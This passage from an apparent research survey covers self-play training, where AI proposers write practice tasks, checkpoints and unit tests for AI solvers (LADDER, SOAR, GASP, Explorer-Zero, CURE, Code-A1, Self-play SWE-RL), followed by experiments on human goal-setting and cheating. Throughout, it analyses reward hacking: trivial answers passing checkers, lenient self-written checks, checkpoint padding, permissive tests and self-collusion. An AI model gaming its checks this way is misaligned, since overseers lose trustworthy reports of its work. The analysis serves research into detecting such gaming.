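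((1 − ε) ÷ (1 − 1/(2κ²)))².

If at least half of the links lead outside, κ is 2, and ε must be below 0.125. If ε is 0.05, the factor is (0.95 ÷ 0.875)², or about 1.18, so the minimum grows by about 18% per round.

The number of theorems can grow exponentially without adding much mathematics. The framework treats each differently written statement as a separate theorem, so ever longer sums and renamed copies would all count. Chen and Li therefore propose another measure, the number of theorems within a few steps of one that the solver can prove. If two solvers can each prove six theorems, but one solver's theorems all lie in a single cluster and the other's are spread over two, the second solver has more theorems within reach.

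This measure matters most when the network has dense clusters with few links between them. Suppose each cluster contains 1,000 theorems, all linked to one another, and each theorem also has one link to each of five other clusters. A proposer that chooses links at random leaves its cluster on only about 0.5% of steps (5 in 1,004).

Chen and Li's improved proposer looks a few steps ahead and favours links that lead to different parts of the network. In a regular network, it leaves its cluster on roughly five steps out of six. They prove an upper bound on the time it needs to spread across the network. This bound is lower than the random proposer's by a factor proportional to the cluster size divided by the square of the number of neighbouring clusters, here 1,000/25 = 40. They have not proved that the random proposer needs as long as its bound allows, but they believe it does in the worst case.

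The proof covers only this very regular kind of network, and the framework assumes that the proposer can list every theorem linked to a given one. The framework also leaves out a common way of making new mathematics, which is to combine two known theorems into a third. Most importantly for reward hacking, Chen and Li's proposer follows a fixed rule and earns no reward. Their result supports seeking variety in practice theorems, but a proposer trained to maximise a diversity score might raise the score without writing better theorems.

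## Easier versions of a hard problem: LADDER and SOAR

Most proposer rewards in earlier systems discourage easy tasks. But a solver that always fails at a hard problem learns nothing from it, and more training on the same set of problems may not change that. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tracked 147 problems that a small language model had failed in all 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of GRPO, the model still failed all eight attempts at more than three quarters of them. Easier versions of a hard problem could give the model something to learn from, if solving them takes skills that are also required for the hard one.

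### LADDER's chains of integrals

Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, had a language model write easier variants of integrals it could not solve, then easier variants of those. An integral asks for a function whose slope at every point equals a given formula. An invented chain might be:

1. ∫ *x*²*e*^*x* d*x*, which needs a technique called integration by parts twice
2. ∫ *xe*^*x* d*x*, which needs it once
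3. ∫ *e*^*x* d*x*, whose answer is *e*^*x* itself

The solver trains on all the variants with GRPO. At first it learns only from those it sometimes solves, and harder ones start to contribute as it improves. The proposer finishes writing the variants before this training starts and earns no reward for them.

A program checks each answer at five random points. It compares the answer's change over a short interval around each point with a numerical estimate of the integral over that interval. For ∫ *xe*^*x* d*x*, the correct answer, (*x* − 1)*e*^*x*, rises by 0.300 between *x* = 1 and *x* = 1.1, which matches the estimate. The wrong answer *xe*^*x* rises by 0.586.

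In early runs, models could pass this check with trivial answers, such as the integration symbol itself. Presumably the program evaluated the unsolved integral and got a matching value. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such answers.

The first test used 100 integrals that GPT-4o could solve and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could not. Training on about 5,000 variants of ten other integrals raised the Llama model's score from 1% to 82%. When it trained on those ten integrals alone, its score never exceeded 3% and soon fell to zero. The model clearly needed easier practice, but the experiment does not show that the practice had to come from hard problems, because it included no comparison with 5,000 ordinary textbook integrals.

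### Variants that were trivial or no easier

When Simonds and Yoshiyama asked only for easier versions, the model repeated itself. They got more variety by suggesting specific changes, such as lowering an exponent, and asking for ten variants at a time. Even then, about 8% of the variants in the Llama experiment were effectively unsolvable, and many more were much harder than the integrals they came from. Changing a single coefficient from 1 to 2 can cause this.

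One of the paper's own examples has the same problem:

| Level | Integral |
|---|---|
| Original | ∫ (*x*² + 1)/(*x*⁴ + 2*x*² + 1) d*x* |
| First variant | ∫ *x*²/(*x*⁴ + 1) d*x* |
| Second variant | ∫ 1/(*x*² + 1) d*x* |
| Third variant | ∫ 1/*x*² d*x* |

The original's denominator is (*x*² + 1)², so cancelling one factor reduces the fraction to 1/(*x*² + 1), which gives the second variant. The first variant is much harder than the original, and its answer combines logarithms and inverse tangents.

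Such mistakes mostly waste computing time. Neither the solver nor the proposer is rewarded for an integral the solver cannot solve, so training does not encourage more of these mistakes. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) addresses them by checking the difficulty of each new version of a programming problem before asking for the next. Training on the resulting 1,012 chains of easy, medium and hard problems improved a model's results on the medium and hard ones.

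### Practice for a single exam question

Simonds and Yoshiyama also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 9,000 variants of questions from past qualifying exams for the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. They stopped at two levels of variants because those at the third level were trivial and no longer related to the original questions. The model's score on the 20 questions of the 2025 exam rose from 50% to 73%.

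For each question that the model still got wrong, LADDER generated about 800 variants, trained the model on them for 100 steps, and then restored it to its earlier state before the next question. This raised the score to 90%, above the 80% of OpenAI's o1. AlphaProof trains on variants of a contest problem in much the same way.

LADDER counted a question as solved if the model gave a correct answer at any point during the 100 steps, and repeated attempts alone would raise the score. The practice did more than provide extra attempts, since the model scored higher with it than with 100 tries at each question. But the rise from 73% to 90% amounts to three or four questions.

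### SOAR rewards measured progress

LADDER relies on its instructions to keep the variants useful. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAR, which also trains the proposer and rewards it only when practice on its questions makes the solver better at real hard problems. This applies the idea of learning progress to a target the proposer did not choose.

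Both roles start as copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The targets are competition problems that this model failed in all 128 attempts. Half are for training, and the other half are for the final test. Each step of the proposer's training works as follows:

1. The proposer writes four sets of 64 questions with answers. It never sees the hard problems.
2. Four copies of the solver train briefly on each set, for ten steps. An answer counts as correct if it matches the proposer's.
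3. Each copy attempts 64 of the hard training problems.
4. Every question in a set earns the same reward, the average accuracy of the four copies minus the solver's accuracy before practice.
5. SOAR discards the copies. If the average reward over three steps exceeds 0.01, however, it keeps one of the improved copies as the new solver, and later sets have to improve on that.

Suppose the solver gets 1 of the 64 hard problems right. After four copies of it practice on one set of questions, they get 1, 2, 2 and 3 right. The average is 2, so each question in the set gets a reward of 2/64 − 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

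As with other rewards for learning progress, trivial and unanswerable questions would earn about zero on average. The proposer cannot gain reward by making the solver forget a skill and then teaching it again, because every copy starts from the same solver. It also cannot copy the targets, because it never sees them. In early trials, Sundaram and colleagues showed the proposer some sample questions, and it often copied them.

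### How much the solver improved

The researchers tested the questions by training fresh solvers on the hard training problems with different practice material added. The scores are the percentage of held-out hard problems that a solver got right at least once in 32 attempts. MATH and HARP are collections of competition problems.

| Practice material added | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 8.2 |
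| 128 questions from a proposer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| 128 questions from a SOAR proposer | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| Questions from the sets that produced a new solver in SOAR | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| 6,750 human-written MATH problems | 22.0 | 16.2 |

On MATH, SOAR's questions were nearly as useful as the same number of human-written ones. Making four times as many attempts at the hard problems, with no added questions, gave a score of only 12.4. However, the solvers remained weak. The questions SOAR collected raised their single-attempt score on MATH from 0.5% to 1.7%.

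The questions also improved performance on a third collection of problems, OlympiadBench, which was not used to compute the proposer's reward. The score rose from 6.9 to 10.6 with questions from the MATH runs and to 12.0 with questions from the HARP runs.

Questions from an untrained proposer sometimes worked as well as SOAR's, but less reliably. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the model could already write useful questions and that the reward taught it to do so more consistently. The model did not get better at solving the hard problems, so writing useful questions seems to be a separate ability from solving them.

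### The comparison with a difficulty reward

The second row of the table covers three proposers trained with Absolute Zero's compromise reward. Some wrote effective questions, but solvers that practised on one proposer's questions made little or no progress on any of the three collections.

These proposers' questions also became much less varied. The last column below uses the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the questions made sense and whether their answers were right.

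| Source of questions | Well-posed | Correct answer | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Proposers rewarded for difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
| SOAR proposers | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) |
| Sets that produced a new solver in SOAR | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

The comparison puts the difficulty reward at some disadvantage. Absolute Zero pairs this reward with a program that computes the right answer, but here the proposer supplied the answers. A wrong answer from the proposer could make an easy question look difficult and so raise the reward for it.

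### Did the answers have to be correct?

Two thirds of the questions that improved SOAR's solver had no correct answer attached. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a model that has stopped improving, whether a question is coherent matters more than whether its answer is correct. A solver might still practise a relevant method on a question whose answer contains an arithmetic error.

The evidence for this is indirect. The sets with more correct answers were also the least varied, and the researchers attribute those sets' poorer results to the lack of variety. A direct test would be to train solvers on the same questions with corrected answers. SOAR worked despite the wrong answers, but it might have worked better with correct ones. In the R-Quest experiment, repairing invalid questions raised the solver's score, which supports the other half of the conclusion, that questions need to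 make sense.

### What measured progress costs

Each SOAR run took 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, to train a small model. Each step uses 16 practice runs, so 200 steps require at least 3,200 practice runs. *CompassPlay* tested a version of SOAR on coding, where 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours. That was more compute than 200 steps took with *CompassPlay*'s own estimate of progress, and the SOAR version's results were worse. However, this was a single run that departed from the original recipe.

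The reward is also noisy. The threshold for keeping an improved solver is 0.01, or 0.64 problems out of 64. If each copy had an independent 2% chance of solving each problem, the average number solved across four copies would have a standard deviation of about 0.56 from luck alone. One set could therefore easily earn more than another without being more useful.

All 64 questions share one reward, so a useless question in a good set gets the same reward as the others. Similarly, EURISKO's rule H59 got credit for other rules' discoveries. A useless question slightly lowers its set's average gain, so training should eventually discourage it, but this effect is small compared with the noise.

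*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) addresses the shared reward by estimating how much each example affects the trained model's final score. It warns that giving one reward to a whole dataset could in principle take thousands of times more compute than ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) rewards software-repair tasks using a gradient comparison like CompassPlay's. It reports that many such tasks are hard for irrelevant reasons, such as requiring specialist knowledge that the target problems don't need.

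Even an exact measure of progress could reward guessing. SOAR checks only final answers, so a set of questions whose answers are mostly small whole numbers might teach the solver to guess such numbers. If several of the hard problems also had such answers, accuracy would rise even though the solver's reasoning had not improved. The held-out problems might not expose this, since the same guesses could work there.

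SOAR also needs hard problems with known answers, and the proposer must have no control over them. Otherwise, it could pick problems on which a little practice produces a quick gain.

### GASP shows the proposer the target

In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) used hard target problems to guide the proposer, without measuring progress on them. They criticise SOAR's reward for taking a lot of compute and for being sparse or noisy when the targets are very hard. Their system builds on Absolute Zero, and its targets are 146 programming problems that earlier training runs had never solved.

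The proposer first sees a target and writes an easier problem, which GASP keeps if the solver succeeds in 30% to 70% of attempts. It then sees only the easier problem and writes a harder version, which GASP keeps if the solve rate is between 10% and 50%. Within these ranges, the rewards are

easier problem: [4*s*(1 − *s*)]⁵

harder version: 10*s*[(1 − *s*)/0.9]⁹.

The first formula gives 1 when *s* is 0.5 and 0.42 when it is 0.3. The second gives 1 when *s* is 0.1 and 0.03 when it is 0.5. Outside the ranges, the proposer loses 0.5.

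In one target problem, the solver must order dishes so that a diner eats as many as possible before the total sweetness or saltiness exceeds a limit. The proposer's easier problem limits only one of the two, so the solver can just choose the dishes with the least of that taste. The proposer's harder version restores the second limit, which brings it close to the target.

Over three training runs, GASP solved 11 of the 146 targets. A target counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts succeeded at some stage of training, and GASP often failed at a solved target the next time the researchers tested it. Absolute Zero and ordinary training solved none, because Jana and colleagues had removed every problem those methods solved. Fresh runs of the same methods might also have solved a few by luck.

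On 216 separate programming problems, GASP solved 33.7% within 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero and 33.1% for training on human-written problems. The researchers used those same 216 problems to choose which version of each GASP model to report, so GASP's small lead over training on human-written problems means little.

A version that wrote only problems of medium difficulty also solved 11 targets, while one that wrote only hard problems solved two. This supports practicing on easier problems, but it doesn't support using the second stage to reach the targets.

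GASP's reward doesn't depend on whether a problem helps with its target. Jana and colleagues found that the proposer often reused a target's story but not its underlying idea, and made problems harder by adding constraints. A filter rejects problems too similar to earlier ones. Without it, the problems became increasingly alike and results varied more between runs.

### Easier problems without a proposer reward

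*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses neither the proposer's reward nor an answer key. When a model's answers to a problem disagree, the paper's system, STONE, has the model write three easier problems. The model attempts each of these eight times, and STONE keeps up to two on which at least six answers match. For a problem about the sum of the fifth powers of three cosines, it kept questions about the sum of the cosines and the sum of their squares.

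STONE also rejects an easier problem if its most common answer matches the original's, since it is then probably the original reworded. This catches copies that comparing the wording would miss, but it may also discard a useful problem that happens to have the same answer.

A frozen copy of the model then reads the worked solutions to the easier problems and assigns probabilities to each word of the solver's attempt at the original. The solver, which sees only the original, learns to match those probabilities. With long reasoning off, this raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 43.6 to 66.3. The same method with correct human-supplied solutions reached 52.0, but that run used much shorter practice attempts, many of which ended before reaching an answer. When both methods used the same settings on a Gemma model, they did about equally well. With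 long reasoning on, STONE raised the Qwen model's average by only 3.1 points.

STONE gives the proposer no reward to exploit and avoids SOAR's thousands of practice runs. But it does not test whether an easier problem helps with the original, and agreement cannot expose a mistake the model makes every time.

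## Agents that define their own checkpoints and tests: Explorer-Zero and self-written unit tests

Most of the systems described so far check every task the same way, by running a program, checking a proof or counting votes. An agent that handles customers' orders needs a different check for each task, because returning a skateboard and cancelling a flight change different records. If the agent also sets its own tasks, it has to supply these checks, and a poor one can give full reward for work the agent never did.

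### A task with its own checking program

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model explore a set of tools, such as those of an online shop, and then write tasks for itself. Each task has four parts:

- **Instruction:** this tells the solver what to do, such as returning a skateboard and taking the refund through PayPal.
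- **Checking program:** this looks up the order afterwards and gives a reward of 1 if the item and payment method are right, and 0 otherwise.
- **Sample solution:** this is code that carries out the task. If it passes the check, the check is at least possible to satisfy.
- **Failure cases:** these are three near misses, such as returning the wrong item. If any of them passes, the check is too lenient.

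A filter runs the code and discards tasks that fail. In the shop, when the model wrote only an instruction and a checking program, 47.7% of its proposals had a check that ran. When it also had to supply a working sample solution, 9.5% passed. The full filter requires all four parts, and 5.2% passed it.

One researcher then read 50 task attempts from each version. Requiring a sample solution made impossible tasks much rarer, but more attempts earned reward without following the instruction. Some checks were so lenient that an agent could pass them by doing nothing.

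The filter made these checks more common, because a check that accepts everything also accepts a broken sample solution. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposed checks accept anything, and 70 of the other 970 come with a solution that works. The filter keeps those 70 and all 30 lenient ones, so the share of lenient checks rises from 3% to 30%. The share rises even though the model gets no reward for writing lenient checks.

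Adding the failure cases removed undeserved rewards from the sample of 50. Many attempts still failed through no fault of the solver, mostly because the instruction lacked a necessary detail. For example, the instruction might be to return "one of my latest orders" when only one particular order passes the check. The sample solution doesn't expose this problem because its author already knows which order to return.

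The same model also writes both the check and the failure cases. If this proposer were rewarded for getting tasks through the filter, it could learn to write absurd failures that even a poor check would reject. Zhou and colleagues kept their proposer fixed, so it could not learn to do this.

Training on these tasks raised the model's average success rate across four environments from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the same model proposed instructions and judged the results without a checking program, reached only 12.9%. People write lenient checks too. Zhou and colleagues found that 40% of the tasks in the benchmark's airline environment counted as solved if the agent took no action, and removed those tasks from their experiments.

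### Explorer-Zero saves its own progress

Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, replaced the written check with a record of what the proposer did. Their system works in simulated environments that it can reset:

1. The proposer explores and declares a task that it intends to do.
2. It carries out the task. When it completes a meaningful part, it can declare a subtask, and the system saves what has changed since the start.
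3. It writes the final instruction, and the system saves the final state.
4. The solver starts from the original state and sees only the instruction. It succeeds if its changes match those in the proposer's final state.

The proposer has already shown that the result is possible, as Alice does when she sets Bob a task to repeat. The saved subtasks also serve as checkpoints, so the solver gets partial reward when it fails.

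This partial reward addresses a weakness of GRPO, which provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. If a solver succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has an 85% chance of containing no success. Getting that chance below 5% would take 299 attempts. Checkpoints can give failed attempts different rewards. If each failed attempt has a 50% chance of reaching one checkpoint and otherwise reaches none, the chance that 16 failed attempts all earn the same reward is about 1 in 33,000.

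### Full reward for an unfinished task

The solver earns 1 if it finishes the task. Otherwise it earns the number of checkpoints it reached divided by the number the proposer declared. With four checkpoints, the rewards are:

| Checkpoints reached | Task finished? | Solver's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 |
| 1 | No | 0.25 |
| 2 | No | 0.50 |
| 3 | No | 0.75 |
| 4 | No | 1 |
| Any number | Yes | 1 |

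Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a solver that reaches all four checkpoints and then fails the task earns as much as one that succeeds. If every attempt in a group reaches all four, GRPO does not favor the ones that succeed.

The problem is worse with fewer checkpoints. In one of the paper's examples, the proposer took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge, declared this a subtask and put the plate back. The instruction was to cool a plate and put it in a cabinet. Since cooling was the only checkpoint, a solver that cooled the plate and stopped would earn the full reward.

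Another example comes from AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as those for music, shopping and payments. The task was to create a playlist and add four songs. The proposer declared three subtasks: logging in, looking through the user's music and creating the playlist. It declared the last one before adding any songs, so a solver that matched all three checkpoints but left the playlist empty would earn a reward of 1.

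Logging in is a trivial checkpoint. The proposer's instructions prohibit declaring such setup steps, but the filter did not remove this one. If it had been the only checkpoint, the agent would have received full reward just for logging in.

The solver can't collect a checkpoint's reward twice, so it gains nothing by going in circles as the bicycle did. But it keeps its partial reward when it fails, whereas potential-based shaping would cancel that reward by the end of the task. Halving the partial reward would be a simple remedy, since failed attempts would still earn different amounts but always less than finishing.

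### Why the proposer doesn't profit from easy checkpoints

The solver does not choose where the checkpoints are. It is a separate model from the proposer, and the two train in alternating phases, with one fixed while the other learns. The solver never sees the checkpoints either, but it can still learn from its rewards to stop early.

The proposer gets no share of the solver's partial reward. For a valid task, it earns

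1 − |2*s* − 1| + 0.3 × number of checkpoints + 0.3 × number of different kinds of action.

The solve rate, *s*, comes from eight attempts and counts only finished tasks. The first part of the formula is the same as R-Zero's reward and is highest when half the attempts succeed. An easy checkpoint that rewards the solver for an unfinished task therefore doesn't raise the proposer's reward through *s*.

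The proposer earns more reward by declaring more checkpoints, whether or not they are useful, so padding a trivial task with them can earn more than setting a good task. Leaving aside the bonus for varied actions, a task that the solver always finishes earns nothing for difficulty but earns 1.2 if it has four checkpoints, while a task of ideal difficulty with no checkpoints earns 1.

A filter guards against the crudest padding by rejecting tasks in which two checkpoints have identical saved changes and descriptions that overlap by more than 60% in wording. Both conditions must hold, so the proposer could still pass the filter by saving the same state twice under the descriptions "Cool a plate" and "Chill the dish in the fridge". Lenat's AM had the same weakness when it counted reworded reasons as new ones.

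### Looking for padding

During training on AppWorld, the average number of subtasks per task rose from about 0.8 to 2.3. The proposer could have learned to build more complex tasks or just to declare more checkpoints.

To find out, Liu and colleagues worked backwards from each proposed task's final state to identify the steps that contributed to it. They compared the proposer with one trained without subtasks. Both took about the same number of steps, but the proposer trained with subtasks made fewer calls to the apps, and a larger share of its steps contributed to the result. This is good evidence that it wasn't adding unnecessary steps.

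However, the method tests the proposer's steps but not its choice of checkpoints. Logging in contributes to almost any task because later steps need the access it provides, so this test would not flag it as padding.

A second, more direct analysis counted checkpoints that either changed something and left more to do or retrieved information from a relevant app. These rose from 0.29 to 0.77 per task, while the total number of checkpoints rose only from 0.89 to 1.19, so the share that met the standard went from about a third to about two thirds. The paper does not explain why the total rose to 1.19 in this analysis rather than to 2.3.

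The smaller total also makes the loophole in the solver's reward more important. By the end, 74% of tasks had at least one checkpoint, so those tasks averaged about 1.6. At least 39% of them must then have had exactly one, and a failed attempt at a task with one checkpoint earns either nothing or the full reward.

### Close to training on human tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the solvers on tasks written by people, using each benchmark's own criteria for success. A solver that had only learned to collect checkpoints would do badly on these tests. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, for a 4-billion-parameter model in the first two environments and a 30-billion-parameter model in AppWorld:

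| Training | ALFWorld (household tasks) | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.14 | 7.03 | 25.15 |
| R-Zero | 24.28 | 24.76 | 47.32 |
| Self-Challenging Agents | 66.40 | 35.69 | 51.93 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.07 | 42.92 | 59.67 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.71 | 49.63 | 62.65 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.57 | 63.26 | 69.20 |

On AppWorld, Explorer-Zero came within three points of an agent trained on human-written tasks. Its own score varied by about that much between repeated evaluations. This matters in practice because creating AppWorld's data took its developers five months. The gaps were larger in the other two environments.

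Without subtasks, the AppWorld score fell from 59.67 to 45.83. It fell to 29.46 when the proposer also wrote its tasks without exploring and the solver's most common final state served as the answer. In ScienceWorld, the corresponding scores were 42.92, 24.70 and 4.80.

Subtasks therefore helped a lot despite the loophole, and in AppWorld they helped most on complex tasks. By the end of AppWorld training, 22% of the solver's attempts earned no reward, compared with 39% without subtasks. But removing subtasks changes both the tasks that the proposer writes and the solver's reward, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from partial reward and how much from better tasks.

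### Tests written by the model they mark

Programmers check code with unit tests, which run a program on a particular input and compare the result with the expected output. Good tests are scarce, so several research groups have trained models to write both the code and the tests. A test that asks a sorting program to sort an empty list is valid, but almost any program passes it. If a model is rewarded for passing its own tests, it can easily earn the reward by writing tests like this.

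*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called CURE, in which one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. The programs earn reward only for passing trusted tests that come with the problem, so easy tests written by the model cannot raise the programs' reward.

The generated tests earn reward for separating good programs from bad ones, where a good program is one that passes all the trusted tests. A generated test that accepts every good program earns one point for each bad program it rejects. A test that rejects any good program loses one point for each bad program it accepts. Suppose that 6 of the 16 programs are good and 10 are bad:

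| Generated test | Good programs accepted | Bad programs accepted | Simple reward | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Useful | 6 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Mistaken | 5 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The simple reward gives 1 to any test that accepts all the good programs, so the trivial test and the useful one get the same score. When the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model with this reward, bad programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time and incorrect tests 14.7% of the time. With CURE's reward, the rates were 36.5% and 9.1%. The simple reward therefore made the tests more permissive than CURE's reward did, but correct tests still rejected bad programs more than half the time.

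CURE raised the accuracy of generated programs by 5.3 percentage points on average. When the model wrote 16 programs and chose the one that passed the most of the model's own tests, the gain was 9.0 points. The CURE paper stresses that the method needs no correct programs for training, but the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that it still relies on trusted tests.

Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call the drift towards trivial tests "permissiveness collapse". They counter it by rewarding a test for how much its results reveal about which programs are correct, as judged by trusted data. A test that every program passes therefore gets no reward. Because a test that only bad programs pass would also be informative, they reward a test only if better programs are more likely to pass it. Their method improved accuracy by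 5.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 7.1 points for a 14-billion-parameter one.

*ZeroCoder* (2026) tries to do without any trusted tests or programs. It warns that weak self-written tests let wrong programs pass. It trains the test writer with a reward based on mutation, which means making small changes to a program and checking whether a test detects them.

### Could one model collude with itself?

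Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that a single model should not write tests for code it can see, because it could write trivial tests and the reward for passing them would offset the penalty for weak testing.

In a simple case of their reward formulas, the program earns the share of tests it passes. A set of valid tests earns 0.5 plus half the share of tests that the program fails. If the program passes 40% of the tests, it earns 0.4 and the tests earn 0.8, for a total of 1.2. If it passes all of them, it earns 1 and the tests earn 0.5, for a total of 1.5. A model that maximised the total would therefore write easy tests.

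It is less clear that GRPO would teach a model to do this. GRPO compares tests only with other tests written for the same request, and the easiest ones would score worst. The paper's experiments don't resolve this question, because its single-model version wrote tests without access to the code.

Code-A1 uses two models, one for code and one for tests, so neither gains from the other's reward. The test writer can then safely read the code and look for weaknesses. A trusted solution checks the tests, and the system discards those that don't run and corrects any wrong expected outputs. The scores are averages on three coding benchmarks:

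| Source of tests in training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Human-written tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One model that cannot see the code | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1's two models | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 did best at every model size, but at the largest size it led the single model by only 0.33 points. Letting the test writer see the code raised the smallest model's average from 55.00 to 56.95.

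Even with separate models, the test writer settled on trivial tests when the researchers rewarded it only for validity, and the code writer's reward rose without a matching gain in skill. Rewarding the test writer only for making programs fail made training unstable. An equal mixture of the two rewards worked best.

With that mixture, the test writer could find faults that people had missed. One program was supposed to list every distinct set of three numbers with a given sum, and it passed all the human-written tests. The trained test writer exposed the program's failure to remove duplicates by trying the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target sum of 0.

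Tests can also be weak without any reward for leniency, because the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests. Chauhan and colleagues cite research in which tests written after the code caught 14% of its faults, compared with 25% for independently written tests, because the later tests repeated mistakes in the code.

### Planting bugs to repair

Wei and colleagues' Self-play SWE-RL trains a 32-billion-parameter model on real software projects. As proposer, the model breaks a project's code and then weakens its tests to hide the bug. As solver, it receives the broken project and a description of the missing tests, and must make all the tests pass.

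The system restores the original test files before grading a repair, so the solver can't pass by editing them. It also erases the project's history, where the solver might find the correct code.

A validity gate checks each bug by running the tests. Enough tests must pass without the bug and fail with it, and weakening the tests must hide some of those failures. The gate also restores the changed files one at a time and requires each restoration to make at least one failing test pass. This catches changes that only make the bug look bigger. Explorer-Zero has no comparable test of whether each checkpoint matters.

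Valid bugs can still be trivial. When the researchers simply asked the model for bugs, it tended to change a single line, for example by setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The solver learned less from these than from bugs made by deleting large pieces of code. Mixing such deletions with bugs made by undoing past changes to the project worked best.

After training, the model's solve rate was 10.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points higher on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It consistently scored higher than a model trained on the same projects with human-written issue descriptions and tests.

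The proposer's reward for difficulty contributed almost nothing to this. When Wei and colleagues gave a fixed reward to any bug that passed the gate, the results were nearly as good. They suspect a solve rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the proposer what makes a good bug. The fixed reward is the same for a one-line bug as for a complex one, so the instructions to delete or undo code probably did more to keep the bugs substantial.

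Besides the randomly failing tests described at the start, Wei and colleagues described another theoretical strategy, in which the proposer makes the program itself fail at random and scrambles the code so thoroughly that the solver cannot find the change. They advise basing tasks on varied real projects, keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, and stopping self-play before it reaches such strategies.

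*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) found a milder problem in a similar system, where one model adds bugs to short programs and repairs them. When only unit tests determined the rewards, the bugs could become less like those found in real code. To counter this, the paper ties the generated bugs to a reference collection.

### Little evidence from everyday use

All these studies trained and tested models in controlled environments, so they provide little evidence about how often deployed agents earn credit by passing their own weak checks. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found that some coding agents working on a benchmark had submitted faulty programs that passed the agents' own checks, and then analysed 249 attempts that failed an independent evaluation. An agent can submit such a program through poor testing alone, so these failures are not evidence of reward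 hacking.

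## People who choose their own goals: experiments on effort and cheating

People also set their own goals and judge whether they have reached them. They can get the reward, which may be money or just the satisfaction of succeeding, by working harder, picking an easier goal, or claiming a success that never happened. In the best-known experiment on false claims, the researchers set the goal. Experiments on easy goals let people choose their own, so results from one kind of experiment don't apply directly to the other.

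### Specific, hard goals

In 1990 the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies of goal setting and found that people with a specific, difficult goal, such as selling 50 magazine subscriptions, achieve more than people who only try to do their best. The studies measured performance on mental tasks, such as solving anagrams, and physical ones, such as sit-ups, sewing and welding.

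Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, summarise this work and its exceptions. Goals did not help people who never adopted them. Goals also did not raise output on some complex tasks, possibly because a hard goal discourages people from experimenting. In negotiations, demanding goals improved one side's result but reduced the two sides' joint profit.

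### Nine words in a minute

Schweitzer and colleagues asked 154 students to make words from seven letters, in seven rounds of one minute each. One group tried to do their best. The other two groups had a goal of nine words per round, which only about the top tenth of people in a pilot study could manage. People in one of these two groups also earned $2 for each round they reached the goal.

The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine valid words. They put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, so lying seemed safe. But an extra round had used different letters for each student, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning anyone's name.

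| | Do your best | Goal, no money | Goal and $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Average share of missed rounds claimed as successes | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| Share of rounds with eight valid words claimed as successes | 15% | 34% | 48% |

Both groups with a goal overstated their results significantly more than the group without one, so a goal could encourage false claims even when no money depended on it. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not significant. The goals did not significantly increase the number of valid words, perhaps because one minute was too short for persistence to help much.

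When a student falls one word short of a goal of nine, an honest mistake can look like a lie, because accepting a single invalid word turns eight into nine. Larger gaps would take several such mistakes. The rate in the group without a goal, 15% of rounds with eight valid words, is a rough estimate of how common these mistakes were. The rates in the other groups were much higher, though each is based on only about 30 rounds. Students with goals also overstated their results more often than they understated them, which carelessness alone would not explain.

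Most students with a goal reported honestly. Those in the paid group took their own earnings from an envelope, and only one took an extra $1 for a round without also claiming to have reached the goal.

The students who lied changed the record, as EURISKO's rule H59 did when it added its name to other rules' discoveries. The students could not lower the goal to six words to make it easier to meet. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that goals people set themselves might affect cheating differently. Being able to choose an easy goal could make lying unnecessary, but people might also find it harder to admit failing at a goal they had chosen.

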